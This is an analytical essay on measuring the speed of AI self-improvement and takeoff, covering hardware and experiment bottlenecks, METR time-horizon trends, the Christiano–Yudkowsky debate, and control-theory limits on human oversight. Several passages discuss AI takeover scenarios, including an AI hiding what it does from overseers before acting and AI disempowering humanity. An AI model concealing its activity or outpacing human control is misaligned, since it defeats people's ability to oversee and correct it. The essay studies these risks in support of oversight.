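Even the speed of a single stream depends on the human activity we compare it with. One commenter on the article equates 50 tokens a second with about 20 words a second, compared with perhaps one for a person typing quickly. That makes the AI about 20 times as fast as a human writer, but the article describes the same speed as "not too far from human reading speed". At multiplying whole numbers, computers are more than ten billion times as fast as people. But if we compare capacity for arithmetic operations, the article's rough estimate implies that a brain could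 run the same language models at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, which is faster than the chip.

Newer chips have since come out, so the figure of 50 tokens a second is out of date. Another participant argues that hardware with a separate circuit for every connection in the model could run about a million times as fast as the brain. The reply is that so much circuitry would cover a large area, and signals would take time to cross it. The participant who proposed the design also doubts anyone would build it, because slower systems that share their hardware earn more per dollar spent.

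Tokens per second is an incomplete measure too, because a smaller model produces tokens faster but usually does worse work, and some models need more tokens than others to reach the same answer. In 1997, chess programs on an ordinary computer could match the best human players only if they had far more time to think. We should therefore base s in the formula on finished work of equal quality. METR's comparison of how long AI agents and people take to do tasks is a better basis than any chip frequency, but it covers whole tasks, including any time spent waiting.

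### Signals, sensors and motors

Light would cover only 300 metres per subjective second for a mind a million times as fast as a person. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70 percent of the speed of light, so a message from London to New York and back takes 53 milliseconds, or almost 15 subjective hours for that mind. The same round trip takes about one subjective second for a mind 20 times as fast as a person, so signal delay is a serious obstacle only at extreme speeds.

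The obstacle would grow as computers improved. Sandberg estimates that computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly than ordinary matter allows, whereas communication has essentially reached its limit, the speed of light. Faster computers must also be smaller if all their parts are to exchange signals within one clock cycle, because light travels only about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second.

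A sensor that takes more samples a second collects less energy in each one. If energy arrives at a rate I and the sensor takes f samples a second, each sample contains I/f. Suppose a million photons a second reach a camera. At 100 images a second, each image contains about 10,000 photons, and the count varies randomly by about 1 percent. At a million images a second, the average is one photon per image, and many images contain none. A faster mind would learn little from the extra images unless it had a brighter light or a larger lens.

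Motors and other actuators are slow mainly because they have to move matter. Sandberg's estimate of the delay between a command and its result, measured in processor cycles, comes to

cycles = f · L · (2/v + K)

where f is the processor's frequency, L the size of the actuator, v the speed of the signal, and K the time the actuator needs to respond per metre of its size. Take a robot arm one metre long that needs half a second to respond, controlled by a processor with a billion cycles a second. The signals take about ten cycles and the movement takes 500 million. To a mind 1,000 times as fast as a person, the half-second would last more than eight minutes. Smaller actuators respond sooner, so tiny laboratory equipment would suffer less than a crane.

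### Training runs, experiments and human review

AI research needs less physical work than building cranes, but it still involves a lot of waiting. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord writes that redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, while designing a better way to train a model takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips, takes decades. AI might shorten each cycle substantially, but Ord expects any generation time to have a lower limit.

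*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines two of the main delays. Training a system from scratch takes months, and improving the algorithms often requires expensive experiments. Both run on chips, so they take just as long however quickly the researchers think. The paper nevertheless concludes that possible workarounds could allow a runaway feedback loop.

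Better algorithms can shorten training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a company could repeat a 90-day training run a year later in 30 days on the same chips. But if it trained a more capable model instead, the run could take 90 days again.

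Experiments use more computing power than the final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Researchers could shorten the fixed time by running many experiments at once. Suppose the 20 fixed days in the first example consist of ten two-day experiments run one after another. With enough chips to run all ten at once, the fixed time falls to two days. If the AI works at 100 times human speed, the whole cycle then takes three days instead of 21, which is 40 times as fast as the original 120-day cycle. However, experiments run at the same time cannot build on each other's results.

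Researchers can also try ideas on small models first, or improve an existing model instead of training a new one. Ord includes the second option as a possible feedback loop, but expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the system stays the same. For example, an AI that repeatedly rewrites only the software around itself does not change the underlying model.

As thinking gets faster, shortening the fixed steps becomes more worthwhile. At 100 times human speed, doubling the speed again saves half a day per generation, while halving the fixed time saves ten days. A company with fast AI researchers would have good reason to use them to shorten the fixed steps. This is the main weakness of treating F as a constant, because Amdahl's law gives the maximum speedup for one way of organising the work, and that maximum changes if the company finds a better way.

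Human review is harder to shorten in this way, because its purpose is often to have people understand what the AI has done. If reviewers take two weeks to check each new system, the cycle can't be shorter than two weeks unless the company starts the next system before the review ends. Cunningham and colleagues note that slow adoption or regulation could keep people in research even after AI could do the work as well for the same cost. Politics can also slow the supply of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

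The share of work that only people can do may shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, and lets the human-only share fall as AI improves. This loosens the human bottleneck in the model, which leaves out the possibility that computing power for training or experiments becomes the next bottleneck.

### When only part of the work speeds up

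Figures for Anthropic suggest that AI speeds up single steps more than the whole process. The company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to numbers collected by Cunningham and colleagues. In a survey published with the Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. METR estimated that the company's overall progress was only about twice as fast as before.

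Amdahl's law could explain a gap of this size. If coding used to take 57 percent of the time and became eight times as fast, with everything else unchanged, the whole process would be twice as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 2.3 times as fast. But the three figures cover different periods and measure different things. More lines of code don't necessarily mean more useful code, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The doubling of progress may also have other causes, such as more computing power.

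AI's direct contributions can be real but small relative to the whole process. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found better algorithms and cut the training time of language models by 1 percent, which is less than a day on a 90-day run.

AI's research skills are also uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people on problems of making a program or algorithm more efficient, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. The same models solve few complex debugging problems. They expect this unevenness to produce growth spurts, which end when the part that AI can't improve starts to dominate. In one version, a system has two necessary processes whose computing costs add up, so that its overall efficiency A follows

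1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose AI improves only the second process, and both efficiencies start at 2, which makes A equal to 1. If A₂ becomes ten times as high, A rises to 1.82. If A₂ becomes 100 times as high, A rises to 1.98, and further improvement in A₂ cannot raise it past 2. Early in the spurt, someone who measured only the second process would see it accelerate sharply and might expect the whole system to do the same.

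A spurt can also end because a process approaches its own limit. If a program already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, even a perfect rewrite can only double its efficiency.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

A shortage of computing power matters less if researchers can get the same results from fewer experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. The table assumes that researchers and computing power have equal weight and computing power stays fixed while AI multiplies the number of researchers. Research effort starts at 1.

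| Number of researchers (start = 1) | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

When σ is 0.5, adding researchers can at most double the effort, however many are added. Having 10,000 times as many researchers produces more than 2,000 times the effort when σ is 2.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. σ is above 1 if companies respond to a 1 percent change in this relative price by changing their ratio of computing power to staff by more than 1 percent. Their estimate was 2.58, which suggests that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other.

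Whitfill and Wu then considered that experiments may have to grow along with the models, because researchers might learn little about a large model from 2024 by experimenting on a small one from 2016. They therefore counted how many experiments near the size of the latest models each company could afford. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, yet companies had spent a growing share of their money on computing. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

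We can't tell from the data which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training computing. The estimate that experiments took up 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 implies a ratio of nine to one, although the two figures may separate research from training differently. A different but constant ratio would not affect σ, but if the ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

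The second estimate also assumes that AI is no better than people at drawing conclusions from small experiments. A company with enough computing power for one full-size experiment can instead run 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of the size. More efficient algorithms don't increase this number, because they improve the efficiency of the full-size model and the small experiments equally. But if AI learned to predict what would work at full size from ever smaller experiments, the same chips could run a growing number of useful experiments, and computing power would be less of a bottleneck.

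Cunningham and colleagues raise another reason why computing power might be hard to replace. They cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme case, capability might follow

C = min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power for training. With T = 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100. Raising A further, even to 1,000, leaves C at 100 until the company gets more chips. They also mention a more optimistic explanation. Researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs precisely because computing power kept growing, and might have found other kinds of improvement if it had not.

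In *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also consider AI that improves chip technology and eventually the whole chain of chip production, so that computing power is no longer fixed. They expect these feedback loops to start more gradually than one limited to software, because they include slower physical steps, but think the loops could still become very fast. A shortage of chips might therefore delay an acceleration without preventing it.

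### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the combined effect of all this on the speed of AI progress. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which better AI speeds up further progress without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training computing. In their model, it requires

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

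They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. For the last factor, tripling algorithmic efficiency appears to add about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on data from past models. To keep the loop going, those seven points must then triple research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point, continuously compounded.

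They compare this with the 16-point rise in Anthropic's models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the entire reported fourfold productivity gain from AI came over that range, productivity rose only about 9 percent per point. They conclude that the feedback loop is probably not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

The result depends heavily on the returns to research. The table repeats the calculation for other values, including 1.2 and 1.9, the lowest and highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. The last row assumes that research inputs still triple each year but algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold, another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

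| Returns to research | Required increase in research effort per index point | Required increase over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 percent | 11.7-fold |
| 1.2 | 13 percent | 7.8-fold |
| 1.9 | 8 percent | 3.7-fold |
| 2.1 | 7 percent | 3.2-fold |

A fourfold increase in research effort would be enough with the two higher values, but the reported fourfold gain applies to people's own work, which is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour has a weight of one-third and σ is 1, making labour four times as productive raises research effort only about 1.6 times, well below every threshold in the table.

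An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average is still 9 percent per point, but the latest rate is 17 percent, above even the highest threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is likely increasing. They mention that the share of OpenAI's research computing devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, although this measures the company's use of AI rather than any gain in research output.

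If AI progress crosses the threshold, the acceleration may be limited to abilities such as improving algorithms, where a computer can easily check the result. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that the feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, so a steady growth rate is only limited reassurance.

Better data could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Because the experiment would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

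## The clocks used to measure AI progress

Managers who estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers need some idea of how much progress a normal year brings. Forecasters also need a baseline for AI. They measure its progress against the calendar, its own earlier pace, the growth of the world economy, and the time AI takes to go from doing some of people's work to doing all of it. The same takeoff can be fast by one of these clocks and slow by another.

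### Calendar time

The best-known calendar figure is the doubling time of METR's time horizon. It varies with the models included and the tasks METR uses to test them.

| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Models since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Models since 2023, larger set of tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
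| Models from 2024 and 2025 | About 3.5 months | About 11-fold |
| Recent models, update of November 2026 | About 3.6 months | About 10-fold |

The doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days because the tests changed. When METR (2026) switched to the larger set of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. Its estimates for two much newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, rose by 55 and 11 percent, so the line through all the models became steeper. METR calls this 20 percent faster progress, but a doubling time about 20 percent shorter means a growth rate 26 percent higher.

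The 3.5-month figure comes from *METR Time Horizons*, and the 3.6-month figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's latest update. According to the report, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The starting date matters because a single doubling time averages over the whole period. If the horizon doubled every seven months for five years and then every three and a half months for two, the average over all seven years would be 5.4 months, which matches neither the earlier pace nor the current one. A short period better reflects the current pace but contains fewer models. METR's first suggestion of a speed-up in 2024 relied on only six data points.

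Errors also matter more over short periods, as they do for rates of evolution. Suppose the true doubling time is four months, and METR's estimate for the newest model is twice as high as it should be. Someone who compares that model with one from a year earlier counts four doublings instead of three, and gets a doubling time of three months. Someone who compares it with a model from six years earlier counts 19 doublings instead of 18, and gets 3.8 months.

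An error of this size is quite possible for the most capable models. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy." *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that to estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

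The required success rate can also change the apparent speed. The table gives METR's values for two models released two months apart, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

In two months, the horizon doubled at a success rate of 50 percent but rose by only 6 percent at 80 percent. The confidence intervals overlap so much that neither change is certain, but a headline based on the 50 percent figures would report much faster progress.

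METR's November update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, which should reduce the noise. It also adds more open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration since 2024 in several measures, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check.

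Naam points out that METR's task times are for generally skilled programmers, and that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. At that speed, a 40-hour task would take the expert four hours. If the factor were the same for every task, using experts' times would make the horizon a tenth as long but would not change the doubling time.

One proposed measure, perplexity, doesn't depend on human working time. It measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published in November 2026 how the perplexity of its models had changed over time and suggested that companies use it to monitor the pace of progress. Unlike the time horizon, perplexity doesn't become harder to measure as tasks get longer, but it doesn't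 show what a model can do with its better predictions.

### Years of past progress

"Two years of progress in one" measures a company's progress against its own earlier pace. AI Impacts, a research group, similarly measured sudden jumps in the history of technology in years of progress at the previous rate. This unit is easy to understand and allows comparisons between very different technologies, but the result depends on which earlier years count as normal.

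A hypothetical index rises by 12 points in 2023, 8 in 2024, 8 in 2025 and 16 in 2026. The rise in 2026 equals two years of progress at the average pace of 2024 and 2025, about 1.7 years at the average pace of all three earlier years, and about 1.3 years at the pace of 2023 alone.

METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled from a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, suggest that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. Either would make the recent year's progress look more exceptional than it was. Naam adds that much of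 Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. A company can speed up in this way without the whole field advancing any faster.

The baseline can also be hypothetical. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast, uses a research progress multiplier, which compares a company's progress with AI to the progress it would make over the same period without AI. The result can differ from a comparison with past progress, because the company may also have hired more people or bought more chips since then.

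METR guesses that about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. The multiplier from AI is then 2/1.2, or about 1.7, rather than 2. This assumes that the contributions add up, and METR considers the 80 percent very uncertain. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If so, the multiplier would be even lower.

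Nobody can observe Anthropic without AI, so estimates of the multiplier rely partly on what researchers believe. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and because individual productivity doesn't show how fast the whole company is moving.

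### World output

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a clock that does not require measuring AI ability. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year period must end before the one-year period starts. Otherwise almost any takeoff would count as slow, because any one-year doubling also lies within a four-year period in which output at least doubles, as long as output does not fall.

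At its usual growth of about 3 percent a year, the world economy takes 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year. A slow takeoff in this sense would be the fastest growth the world economy has ever had, and it would begin before AI reached its full effect.

This is why Christiano writes that slow takeoff means larger effects sooner. Suppose superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, arrives in year ten of both a fast takeoff and a slow one. In the fast takeoff, output grows by 3 percent a year until then and reaches 1.34 times its starting level. In the slow takeoff, output grows by 3 percent a year for six years and then doubles in four, reaching 2.39 times its starting level. People in the slow takeoff have four years of obvious upheaval in which to prepare, while people in the fast one see an almost ordinary economy until superintelligence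 arrives.

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky called it disingenuous to say that a slow takeoff brings larger effects sooner. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later. Suppose it arrives in year 20 in the slow world, and output starts its four-year doubling in year 16. In year 10, output there is still growing at 3 percent, while superintelligence is already transforming the fast world. The slow world sees larger effects sooner if we count back from the arrival of superintelligence, but it sees them later if we count forward from today.

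Yudkowsky's more serious objection is that output may not respond to AI until it's too late. He expects growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. In his view, world output tends to stay on trend because so much economic activity requires permission. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time goes to bureaucracy, so an AI that designs one in an hour would change very little. He also argues that nearly having an ability can be very different from having it. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would have reason to do nothing suspicious, whereas one that could hide everything might act.

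Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano concerns chimpanzees. Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the technology of the human brain but far less than 10 percent of the human impact on the world. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, while companies will try to make every AI system useful, so usefulness should grow more smoothly. Yudkowsky maintains that the example still shows that a small change in design can produce a very large gain in general ability, and that nothing guarantees engineers will find enough profitable intermediate designs first.

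Christiano's reply is a good reason to expect some economic effects before superintelligence, but a weaker reason to expect output to double in four years, because that also requires companies and governments to adopt AI quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has likewise argued against using economic output to time a takeoff, since people could lose control over the future before growth changes noticeably. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates a roughly 15 percent chance that AI could disempower humanity before it adds 3 trillion dollars a year to the economy. This could happen if, for example, AI companies used their best systems to develop better ones instead of selling access.

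### From 20 percent of tasks to all of them

Davidson mainly uses the time from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could do all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2022. Unlike Christiano's measure, this one includes tasks that AI could do even if no company uses it for them.

His probabilities for the length of this period assume that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100. They vary considerably with the choice of tasks and the computing power needed to train such an AI.

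| Takeoff takes less than | Tasks in the world economy | The same, if training needs far less computing power | Tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25 percent | 40 percent | 10 percent |
| 3 years | 50 percent | 70 percent | 30 percent |
| 10 years | 80 percent | 90 percent | 70 percent |

The same forecast from Davidson shows a slower takeoff when he counts tasks in AI research than when he counts tasks in the world economy. He expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. In his forecast, AI can therefore do 20 percent of AI research before it can do 20 percent of the world's tasks, so takeoff measured across the world economy starts later, when progress is already faster.

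The model measures the distance in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. If AI that does everything needs G times as much effective compute as AI that does 20 percent, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, then

years of takeoff = ln G / ln g

Davidson's best guess for G is 10,000. He thinks effective compute will probably grow more than fivefold a year during this period and could grow a hundredfold. Takeoff would last 5.7 years at the lower rate and two years at the higher. But G might be much smaller. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and training a model three times as large takes about ten times as much compute. If G were 10, takeoff would last about 17 months at the lower rate and six months at the higher.

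Davidson also gives reasons the distance could be much larger. AI may be far better at some tasks than at others, and it could reach 20 percent by methods that are useless for the rest. He notes that people may already have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, without coming close to automating everything. If AI reaches 20 percent through an easy group of tasks, starting the clock there would make the takeoff look slow.

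Another difficulty is that nobody can directly observe what AI could do if companies used it everywhere. Davidson expects this ability to rise from 20 to 100 percent in about three years, but thinks actual use would take about ten years to rise from 20 to over 95 percent, provided that AI does what people want. Workers and companies might resist it, and people might hesitate to hand over important decisions. If AI has goals of its own and can act on them, he expects its impact to grow faster than its abilities, because its impact would no longer depend on people deploying it.

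### A higher level or a rising rate

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI can do. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. AI is clearly more useful for research than it was in March. Figures for only two dates can't show whether its improvement is speeding up, since the success rates could have risen steadily or mostly at the end.

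Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's contribution to it keeps growing, which a high level of automation doesn't guarantee. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an unchanged rate otherwise, but he argues that the company's unreleased models rule out this reading.

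Naam separates the two issues in his criticism of the forecasts based on METR's chart. On the question of level, he finds that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Forecasts that convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons give a horizon 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. If experts really are ten times as fast as METR's programmers, that could explain most of the gap but would leave more than a threefold difference.

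A constant gap between the time horizons on the benchmark and on real tasks only delays the forecasts. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, real tasks stay 20 months behind the benchmark. If the horizon on real tasks instead doubles only every eight months, the gap grows from 33-fold to 264-fold in two years.

Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would be a much bigger problem for the forecasts. His evidence for this is weaker, because it covers only June to October and a success rate of 80 percent. OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks at least roughly doubled from March to October, so progress may look faster if a 50 percent success rate is enough. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on METR's tests also depended on the success rate used.

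### One year by every clock

Suppose the time horizon has doubled every seven months for years, and a company then makes five years of progress in twelve months. At the old pace, five years is 8.6 doublings. The table shows the same twelve months on several clocks and measures, along with the assumptions behind each conversion.

| Clock or measure | Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | The horizon doubles every 1.4 months | The horizon reflects all the progress and remains measurable |
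| Epoch Capabilities Index | A gain of 43 points | Each doubling still corresponds to five points, as Naam reports for the 80 percent horizon |
| Past progress at the seven-month pace | 5 years | The seven-month pace is the right baseline |
| Past progress at a four-month pace | 2.9 years | A more recent pace is the right baseline |
| Progress without AI's help | 2.8 times as fast | AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration |
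| AI's subjective time | A quarter of the old pace | AI does the research and runs 20 times as fast as people |
| World output | Growth of 3 to 13 percent | At the low end, nobody outside the company uses the new AI; at the high end, the economy fully adopts AI that can do 20 percent of tasks |
| From 20 to 100 percent of tasks | Takeoff would take about 14 months | The year begins at 20 percent, the distance is 10,000-fold, and effective compute used to grow fivefold a year |

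The upper figure for world output uses Davidson's estimate that AI able to do 20 percent of tasks could add about 10 trillion dollars a year to an economy of roughly 100 trillion. Even then, growth would be below the 19 percent a year needed to double output in four years. The takeoff would already be very fast by Davidson's measure, but whether it counts as slow or fast by Christiano's definition would depend on the following years.

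Small differences in the baseline become large when they compound. If the horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every seven months, it grows 380-fold in five years, to about 15,200 hours, or 7.6 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. If "past progress" instead means a doubling every four months, the horizon doubles 15 times in those five years and reaches 655 years of work. METR could hardly pay someone to spend even 7.6 years on a test task.

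## What the relativity of speed implies for claims of fast AI self-improvement

The same twelve months of AI progress can look fast by the calendar and slow by the AI's own clock. A sceptic might try to dismiss the whole subject with a short argument:

1. To call a process fast is to compare it with a clock.
2. No clock is the right one.
3. So the claim that AI could improve itself quickly states no objective fact, only the speaker's choice of clock.

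The first premise holds up well, since even a believer in absolute time has to measure speeds by comparing processes. The second is more doubtful, because the calendar is a better standard for the shape of growth than a clock devised for one particular case. But even if no clock were better than any other, the conclusion would not follow. Similarly, no currency is the right one, and a day's wage can be 100 in one currency and 15,000 in another, but the number of loaves of bread it buys does not depend on which currency we use to state it.

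A comparison between two named processes, like the one between the wage and the bread, doesn't depend on which clock we use. Suppose an AI company develops six generations of models while its safety team completes three full evaluations. That is two generations per evaluation, whether we time the work by the calendar or by the AI's subjective time. If the third model starts helping to build the fourth before anyone has finished testing the third, that order is also the same by every clock.

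The argument shows that "AI could improve itself quickly" is incomplete until the speaker says what the improvement would outpace. Two people can disagree about the sentence without contradicting each other if one is comparing AI improvement with legislation and the other with laboratory experiments. Once the speaker names the process used for comparison, the claim is true or false, and a sceptic needs evidence about both processes to reject it.

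### People who look like statues

The opposite mistake is to treat the AI's own timescale as the only one that matters. One argument about AI risk starts from a mind that thinks ten million times as fast as a person. Its proponents illustrate the difference with a slow-motion film of a crowd in which hardly anyone seems to move. They say we would look like plants or rocks to a fast mind, and that it could clear us away as easily.

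The film does convey something true, since a mind only 100 times as fast as a person has more than eight subjective minutes to think during a five-second pause in a conversation. But the figure of ten million comes from comparing transistors with brain cells, which is a poor guide to how fast an AI thinks. The film also shows only how people would look to the fast mind, not what that mind could do in the meantime.

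Most of a fast mind's physical actions would not speed up with its thoughts. Moving a robot arm along the same path in a hundredth of the time takes 100 times the speed and therefore 10,000 times the kinetic energy. The motors must also supply that energy in a hundredth of the time, so they need a million times the power. The mind's own lorries and building sites would look as motionless to it as people do.

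People can look motionless to a fast AI without being helpless, because slow agents can control fast processes if they make arrangements in advance. For example, a fuse cuts off a dangerous current in a fraction of a second, although the electrician who fitted it took an afternoon.

The argument is stronger where an AI can act through other computers, because those actions can be fast too. An AI could also hold thousands of conversations at once, each at ordinary human speed, and gain great influence without any one person answering faster. An AI that could manage without people would no longer have to wait for them. The danger of a given speed of thought therefore depends on which actions it speeds up.

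### How much time people have to respond

For anyone who wants to keep AI under control, the useful comparison is between how fast AI changes and how fast people can respond. Bostrom classified takeoffs this way in *Superintelligence* (2014). The table combines durations from *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, with Sandberg's account of what people could do in each case.

| Takeoff | Duration | What people have time to do |
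|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Respond with carefully considered action |
| Moderate | Months or years | Take some action, especially action they planned beforehand |
| Fast | Minutes to days | Nothing that depends on a human decision |

The durations are only a rough measure of what people have time to do, so the same takeoff can be moderate for one institution and fast for another. By duration, a takeoff of three weeks falls between "moderate" and "fast". Three weeks gives the operators of a data centre plenty of time to switch off the machines, but a parliament might not have scheduled a debate by then. A takeoff of three years would give an emergency committee time for about 150 weekly meetings, but would end before governments could finish a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate.

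*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it "simply absurd" to expect AI to go from clearly below human level to obviously above it in hours or days, because scientific and engineering projects don't work on such short timescales. The history of past projects mostly shows how long research takes when people do the thinking, which is what AI would change. Training runs and experiments that take weeks or months are better evidence, because they would still take time if the researchers were AI systems. They are strong evidence against a takeoff in hours, but much weaker evidence against one in a year or two.

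If a moderate takeoff is the most likely of the three classes, preparation is especially valuable. In a slow takeoff people could work out responses as they went, and in a fast one they could rely only on automatic safeguards such as the fuse. Sandberg calls pre-planned responses "cached" actions, like data a computer keeps ready for immediate use.

### Gaps between computing, control and values

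Sandberg distinguishes two gaps that open up as computers become faster. A cybernetic gap is a difference in speed between a computer and whatever is supposed to control it. An ethical gap is a difference in speed between the computer and the people who must set its goals. For example, a filter that deletes illegal posts within a millisecond keeps up with the posts, so there is no cybernetic gap, but there is an ethical gap if courts need years to decide which posts are illegal.

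Control theory, the mathematics of steering and regulating systems, allows a more precise statement of the cybernetic gap. Suppose that a disturbance x grows at the rate a, and that a controller pushes back in proportion to the size it measured some time T ago. Then

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T)

where k is the strength of the correction. If a·T is less than 1, the controller can choose a k that brings the disturbance back to zero. If a·T is 1 or more, no choice of k works. A weak correction doesn't stop the growth, and a strong one overshoots, as when someone steering a boat turns the wheel too far because the boat responds late.

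The delay has to be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. The controller therefore has to react within 87 minutes if the disturbance doubles every hour, and within 87 seconds if it doubles every minute. The product a·T has no unit, so it is the same whether time is measured in seconds or years. It also stays the same if the disturbance and the controller both become ten times as fast, and Sandberg likewise notes that nothing changes if both speed up. A controller who can predict the disturbance or shut the system down can cope with longer delays, so the condition isn't a general limit on human oversight.

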